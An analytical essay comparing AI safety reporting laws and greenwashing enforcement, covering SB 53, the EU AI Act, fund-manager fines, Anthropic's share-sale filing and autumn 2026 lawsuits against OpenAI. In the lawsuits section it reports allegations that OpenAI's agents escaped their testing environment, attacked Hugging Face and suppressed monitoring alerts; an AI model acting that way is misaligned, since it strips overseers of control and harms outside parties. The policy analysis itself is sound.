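Three laws require reports from frontier developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York rewrote its RAISE Act to resemble SB 53, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. Most developers meet the EU's safety duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both must still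 comply with the AI Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | A safety framework; a report with each new frontier model | Largely the same as in California | A summary of the training data; summaries of safety documents in some cases |
| What goes to officials | Summaries of risks from models used inside the company, normally every three months; serious incidents within 15 days | Serious incidents within 72 hours | Technical documents on request; under the code, a full safety framework and a report on each of the riskiest models; serious incidents |
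| Who receives or checks it | The Office of Emergency Services receives filings; the attorney general can sue | A new office in the state's financial regulator; the attorney general can sue | The Commission's AI Office, which can demand documents and test models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

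A developer with €10 billion in revenue could owe €300 million in Europe but only $1 million for a single violation in California. The European Commission can also test a model itself, while California has no routine procedure for checking whether a report is true. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators but does not require them to use any. Illinois will require a yearly audit starting in 2028.

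California's heaviest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. As with power plants, a threshold like this may push activity below it. A developer could build a very capable model with less computing power, perhaps by training it on a larger model's answers. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Commission can also designate models trained with less.

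### The first filings

SB 53 lets a developer include the required model report in a system card, so much of what California now requires looks like what developers already published. But the law makes it harder to omit a subject. The separate framework that Anthropic published in December 2025 to comply with SB 53 covered nuclear and radiological weapons, along with biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. Two months later, the company dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from its voluntary policy without explanation. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes these weapons, so a developer can't simply leave them out of the framework the law requires.

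The law also makes a developer follow the framework it publishes, but vague wording in a framework weakens this duty. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards against misaligned behavior. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability "High", and the group read the framework as requiring the safeguards at that level. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Two readers of an emissions report are unlikely to disagree this much about what the company promised to measure, even if the report is false.

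Most European filings are confidential. Under the code, developers send their safety frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, and publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. New York will have no filings until 2027.

### Numbers and narrative

Few of the required items resemble the figures that worked in the three studies.

| Item | Form | Can the public compare developers? |
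|---|---|---|
| Release date, languages and intended uses (California) | Short facts | Yes, but they reveal little about danger |
| Assessment of catastrophic risks (California) | Narrative, with test results the developer selects | Rarely |
| Serious incidents (California) | Private reports, with an anonymized yearly summary from 2027 | No |
| Size of the training data (EU) | Broad ranges on a public form | Only roughly |
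| Computing power and energy used in training (EU code) | Numbers on a standard form | No, because the form is confidential |

The public range for text data can reveal little about how much text a model was trained on. Its middle option runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process, so two models could fall in the same range even if one was trained on 10,000 times as much text as the other.

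System cards contain many numbers, but developers choose the tests. A model that refuses 95% of requests in its developer's jailbreak test isn't necessarily safer than one that refuses 90% in a competitor's, because the first test might be easier. Until developers run the same tests under the same conditions, their scores are closer to narrative disclosures than to emissions figures, which companies report in a common unit, tons of carbon dioxide.

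The confidential figures may also do less good than lawmakers hope, because competitors, customers and journalists can't react to them. In Tomar's study, American sites showed no significant improvement while they reported only to the EPA. The parallel isn't exact, because the EPA collected figures without limiting emissions, whereas the AI Office can order a developer to reduce a risk.

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) cite the British emissions result to argue that all large companies should report AI risks in a standard form. They searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgment of 24 risks. Among the top 100, 32% acknowledged none. Developers of general-purpose models mentioned discrimination far more often (85%) than AI misalignment (15%), although the sample excluded some leading developers because they weren't listed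 on a stock market.

Their survey is a useful starting point, and they recommend that companies also state which safeguards address each risk. But the British law required companies to report their total emissions in tons. A sentence acknowledging that misalignment exists is a much weaker disclosure, which a company could add to its annual report without changing anything else.

Some facts about AI safety would fit the stronger form of disclosure. Developers could publish the share of conversations that ran without a required safeguard, the number of accounts exempt from it, and the typical number of days from the report of a serious fault to its confirmed repair. These figures would need common definitions and outside checks, since a count based on Anthropic's own logs would have missed its contractors' unfiltered conversations.

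These duties could be as fragile as the climate rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and Congress has repeatedly considered overriding them. Overlapping laws offer some protection. California's SB 253 would still produce emissions figures for large companies if the EPA's program ended, though not for each site. A developer that must write a safety report for the EU would save little work if California repealed SB 53. The repeal would affect the public more, because most of the European report is confidential.

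## Legal penalties for false green claims

Reporting laws specify what companies must publish, but authorities usually pursue false green claims under older laws against misleading investors or customers. They have used these laws to fine several fund managers, including DWS, the asset management arm of Deutsche Bank. Similar laws already apply to AI developers, and in November 2026 California's attorney general used one to sue OpenAI over its safety assurances.

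### How an insider exposed DWS

In its annual report for 2020, DWS counted €459 billion of investments as "ESG integrated", meaning that its analysts weighed environmental and social risks when choosing them. Desiree Fixler, its head of sustainability, thought this greatly exaggerated what the analysts did. DWS dismissed her in March 2021, and her allegations became public that August, as ESG Today's *Deutsche Bank's DWS Fined $27 Million for Greenwashing* recounts. DWS denied them, but its shares fell by about 14% in a day. In its next annual report, DWS used a stricter definition and counted only €115 billion of ESG assets.

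The American investigation ended first. In *Deutsche Bank Subsidiary DWS to Pay $25 Million for Anti-Money Laundering Violations* (2023), the SEC announced penalties of $19 million over ESG claims and $6 million over unrelated failures to guard against money laundering. DWS had told clients that it followed a written policy for considering ESG factors in its research. The SEC alleged that DWS failed to carry out parts of that policy from 2018 to 2021 and had no adequate procedure for ensuring that its public statements were accurate. DWS settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to Kramer Levin's *Investment Adviser Settles SEC Enforcement Action Concerning Alleged Misstatements*. Stradley Ronon's *SEC Continues to Focus on ESG* notes that the SEC did not allege any false statement in the funds' prospectuses.

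German police searched DWS's offices in May 2022, and the chief executive resigned the next day. In April 2025 Frankfurt prosecutors fined the company €25 million over slogans such as "ESG is an integral part of our DNA", which they found "did not correspond to reality" (AFP, *German asset manager DWS fined 25 mn euros for 'greenwashing'*, 2025). DWS accepted the fine and conceded that its marketing had been "sometimes exuberant". The fine did not affect that quarter's results because DWS had already set the money aside (Claims Journal, *Deutsche Bank's DWS Pays $27M in German Greenwashing Case*, 2025). It equalled about two weeks of the previous year's profit, which was roughly €650 million, and was far less than shareholders lost on the day the allegations came out.

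### Funds that owned what they had promised to exclude

Outsiders could not see how DWS's analysts worked. The Australian cases were easier to prove because they mostly concerned what funds owned.

Mercer, which runs a large pension fund, advertised seven "Sustainable Plus" options as excluding certain industries. Investment Magazine's *Mercer Super pays $11.3m greenwashing penalty* (2024) reports that these options invested in 15 companies that extracted or sold carbon-intensive fossil fuels, including BHP and Glencore. They also held alcohol and gambling companies. Mercer admitted that its statements were misleading, and the Federal Court ordered it to pay A$11.3 million.

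Vanguard had promised that one of its bond funds would screen out issuers with significant business in fossil fuels and some other industries, but many of the issuers had not been researched. The court imposed a penalty of A$12.9 million, which ASIC, the Australian securities regulator, called the highest yet for greenwashing. ASIC had first sought A$21.6 million. The court gave Vanguard a 25% discount for cooperating, according to Ashurst's *Federal Court approves ASIC's second civil penalty of $12.9 million*, so Vanguard saved about A$4.3 million.

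Vanguard had admitted the conduct that the court penalized. ASIC lost on the main issue Vanguard contested, the wording of part of its product disclosure statement (Gilbert + Tobin, *Largest greenwashing penalty so far of $12.9m imposed on Vanguard*). A third fund, Active Super, fought its case, and the court found that it had held securities it claimed to have eliminated or restricted. The court ordered it to pay A$10.5 million (ASIC, *Active Super ordered to pay $10.5 million penalty*).

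| Case | Claim | What contradicted it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| DWS, United States | We follow a written ESG policy | Parts of the policy that staff had not carried out | Settlement without admission, $19 million |
| DWS, Germany | We are a "leader" and ESG is in our "DNA" | The company's actual practices, investigated with office searches | Fine accepted without appeal, €25 million |
| Mercer | These options exclude certain industries | Lists of holdings | Admission and court judgment, A$11.3 million |
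| Vanguard | We screen the fund's bond issuers | Gaps in the research behind the screen | Admission and court judgment, A$12.9 million |
| Active Super | We have eliminated or restricted certain investments | Lists of holdings | Contested court judgment, A$10.5 million |

Most of these companies had made claims specific enough to be false, their own records showed that the claims were false, and the authorities had the power to obtain those records. Fixler's word alone would have proved little against a large company that denied everything, but investigators learned from it which documents to ask for.

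### Why vague claims often escape

When a company says it cares about the planet, a court has little to check against its records. American courts call such statements "puffery" and often dismiss fraud suits based on them, because a reasonable investor would not rely on them. In 2019, for example, a federal appeals court rejected a suit by Cigna shareholders over the insurer's general statements about its commitment to integrity and legal compliance.

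Vague wording gives a company less protection when its audience is ordinary customers. In 2022 a judge in Washington, D.C. dismissed a lawsuit over Coca-Cola's image as a sustainable company, partly because many of the statements were aspirations. An appeals court revived the case two years later, ruling that aspirational statements, taken together, could still mislead consumers. DWS accepted the German fine over its slogans, so no court had to decide whether a claim about a company's "DNA" can be false.

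The European Union has banned many vague green claims. Since September 27, 2026, a directive adopted in 2024 has barred companies from calling a product "eco-friendly" or "green" unless they can show recognized excellent environmental performance. Companies also may not claim that a product is carbon neutral because they bought offsets. A claim about future performance, such as "climate neutral by 2040", requires a public plan with measurable, dated targets and regular progress checks by an independent expert. That requirement would have caught many of the corporate targets that disappeared before 2020. It has applied for only about ten weeks, so it is too early to tell whether it works.

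A second EU law, the Green Claims Directive proposed in 2023, would have gone further by requiring companies to have environmental claims independently verified before using them in marketing. In June 2025 the European Commission said it intended to withdraw the proposal, objecting that it would burden some 30 million very small businesses, and negotiations stopped.

### Whether liability makes claims truer or only fewer

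Suppose a green claim would earn a company €2 million, and proving it would cost €500,000. If the claim is false, the company faces a 20% chance of a €15 million fine. That expected loss of €3 million exceeds the gain, so the company should drop the claim. If the claim is true, the company can prove it and still gain €1.5 million. But a small competitor whose equally true claim would earn only €300,000 would lose money by proving it, so it will keep quiet. A third company may replace a false claim with one too vague to punish, unless the law also bans vague claims.

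Companies do seem to be saying less. South Pole, a climate consultancy, surveyed about 1,400 companies with climate targets and reported in early 2024 that 58% were cutting back on what they said about climate, a practice known as "greenhushing". The figure is only a rough guide because the companies described their own behavior and South Pole sells carbon credits. The effect was easier to see in Canada. A June 2024 law required companies to back environmental claims about their business with an "internationally recognized methodology", without saying which methods qualified. Pathways Alliance, a group of oil sands producers, promptly removed almost everything from its website. In its 2025 budget, the government proposed repealing parts of the law.

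A clearer standard had a better result in Europe. Since May 2025, an investment fund with a word like "sustainable" in its name has had to invest at least 80% of its money in line with that name and exclude most fossil fuel companies. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, reviewed nearly 1,000 notices that large fund managers had sent to investors about the change. In about two-thirds of cases the fund changed its name, and in more than half it tightened its investment policy. Funds with more money in fossil fuels were more likely to drop the green word, so the claims that disappeared were disproportionately the doubtful ones. Some of the funds that kept the label changed what they owned.

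Readers can't tell from Pathways' empty website which of its claims were false. The fund rule gave managers a definite standard to meet, while the Canadian law left companies unsure what it required. None of this evidence compares the remaining claims with independent measurements, so there is still little support for the idea that liability makes claims more accurate. Liability probably works best alongside a duty to publish, since a company that must report its emissions can't avoid liability by saying nothing.

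### Laws that already cover false claims about AI

American consumer-protection law bans deceptive claims about any product, so no new law is needed to punish a false claim about an AI model. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission settled with Workado, which had advertised that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. The agency alleged that the tool scored 53% on ordinary writing. A 2024 Texas case came closest to addressing a safety claim. Pieces Technologies, which sells AI software to hospitals, had advertised a "severe hallucination" rate of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled without a fine, but agreed to disclose how it calculated such figures.

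The SEC has pursued "AI-washing", or exaggerated claims about using AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle allegations that they had claimed AI abilities they didn't have. In 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company, over claims that its drive-through system removed the need for human order-takers, when people were still handling most orders. The SEC imposed no fine on Presto. These cases all involved overstating how well a product worked, and none concerned a catastrophic danger.

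Besides requiring reports, California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also forbids the largest developers to make such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

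Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows how much the exemption matters. Its list of users not covered by the bioweapons classifiers was specific, and the company's own records contradicted it, much as Mercer's holdings contradicted its website. But Anthropic apparently didn't know that the classifiers were off for its contractors, so a court would have to decide whether its failure to check was reasonable. An exemption like this sensibly protects honest mistakes, but if courts read "reasonable" generously, it could also reward a developer for not checking.

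No action under this clause appears to be public so far. A watchdog's complaint, such as the Midas Project's about GPT-5.3-Codex, has no legal force unless the attorney general acts on it.

### Anthropic's threshold, in three drafts

Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026, which exposed it to much larger liability. Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a material falsehood in the registration statement, the document that describes the company to buyers, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. If a company sold $10 billion of shares and a falsehood later pushed the price 10% below the offer price, it could owe those buyers up to $1 billion, whereas the largest fine for a single violation of SB 53 is $1 million.

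Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk (ABC News, 2026). One passage covers the threshold in its safety policy for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of that passage. The first, filed on October 26, warned that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, the company added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

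Securities law gives companies a reason to make the November 2 change. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Facebook for describing misuse of its users' data as a possible risk when the company knew it had already occurred. Anthropic has not publicly explained its edit, and METR's November 5 criticism of its August risk report may have influenced the later one. Even so, the filing quickly made a safety admission public. Zinner found no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

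The admission is hard to check. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic states that it does not consider the model to have met the threshold. The two documents don't conflict, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's expectations. But Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Under the Supreme Court's 2015 Omnicare decision, an opinion in a registration statement can mislead investors if it omits important facts about its basis. Investors would have to identify such a fact, but most of the relevant forecasts are confidential.

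Investors' interests also differ from the public's. A developer that hides a danger may harm outsiders while increasing its profits, and securities law gives shareholders little reason to complain until the share price falls. Even thorough risk warnings can understate the danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the October version played down the danger "quite a lot" and tried to make Anthropic sound like a normal company.

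### The lawsuits of autumn 2026

California's complaint against OpenAI is the most direct test of a developer's safety claims so far. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but broke its own policies and missed signs that its agents had escaped the testing environment weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint's cover names the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53.

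Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that California wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the disputed practices. OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem every major developer has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack.

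California has a specific claim to investigate and the power to demand records. Its attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). But he alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. The police who searched DWS could look for records themselves instead of relying on the company to choose what to hand over.

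Other states have sued over ChatGPT's effects on its users. On October 14, eight attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits that share long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while concealing risks to children and other users (State AG Report, *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*), and Texas has brought a similar case.

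Public Citizen and three other nonprofits took the opposite approach on November 12, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) accepts what the companies say about the dangers of AI. It quotes Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" and similar warnings from other executives. It then adds, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." The nonprofits want a court to block further development of frontier models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). One obstacle is that private plaintiffs under this law must show that they themselves lost money or property, though an organization can sometimes meet this requirement by showing that it had to divert its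 own resources.

| Case | Main accusation | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas and Pieces Technologies | Advertised an inaccurate error rate | Settled without admission or fine |
| SEC against Delphia and Global Predictions | Claimed AI abilities they lacked | Settled, $400,000 in total |
| California against OpenAI | Gave misleading assurances about testing and oversight | Allegation |
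| Eight states, Florida and Texas against OpenAI | Endangered users, especially children, and misled people about it | Allegations |
| Public Citizen and others against five developers | Build technology they know to be dangerous | Allegation |

These lawsuits could make developers less candid. California's complaint cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts, and the nonprofits' complaint cites a passage in Anthropic's filing about the scale of a possible catastrophe. Cooperation between developers also carries legal risk. AI users in Florida and California have brought an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google over their public agreement to "pace the frontier" by slowing development together (Law360, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*). A cautious lawyer might advise a developer to publish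 only what the law requires, which would threaten voluntary documents such as Anthropic's risk reports.

Courts could reduce that risk by being more lenient with developers that correct their claims promptly and voluntarily, as the Australian court did when it rewarded Vanguard's cooperation. Full immunity would go too far, because a developer could then publish false assurances and correct them only when it was about to be caught.

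### What insiders know, and what protects them

An auditor answers the questions in its contract, using the records it receives. An employee may know which questions the company left out, which test staff stopped running after a bad result, or what a manager said when an engineer objected. Fixler knew how DWS used the label "ESG integrated" in practice, but an auditor who checked only whether DWS had correctly added up the assets under that label could have approved the total.

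Insiders can also be mistaken, or angry at a former employer, so their allegations need checking. Checking them took more than two years in the American case against DWS and over three and a half in the German one. At that pace, an AI developer could replace a model several times before anyone settled whether the developer's claims about it were true.

SB 53 protects frontier developers' employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The developer may not punish them for such reports or forbid the reports by contract. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have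 dismissed the employee anyway. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

These protections don't cover an engineer whose job has nothing to do with safety incidents, or anyone who goes to the press. They also exclude contractors, although some of Anthropic's may have been well placed to notice that its classifiers were off. At listed companies, federal law bans retaliation against people who report suspected securities fraud, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that this includes employees of a listed company's contractors. Anthropic's contractors therefore have some protection they lacked before its share sale, provided their concern is about misleading investors.

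Money can matter as much to whistleblowers as protection. The SEC pays them 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million, so a penalty the size of DWS's could bring an informant between $1.9 million and $5.7 million. SB 53 offers no reward, and employees who leave a developer can lose shares worth a lot of money. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists revealed it.
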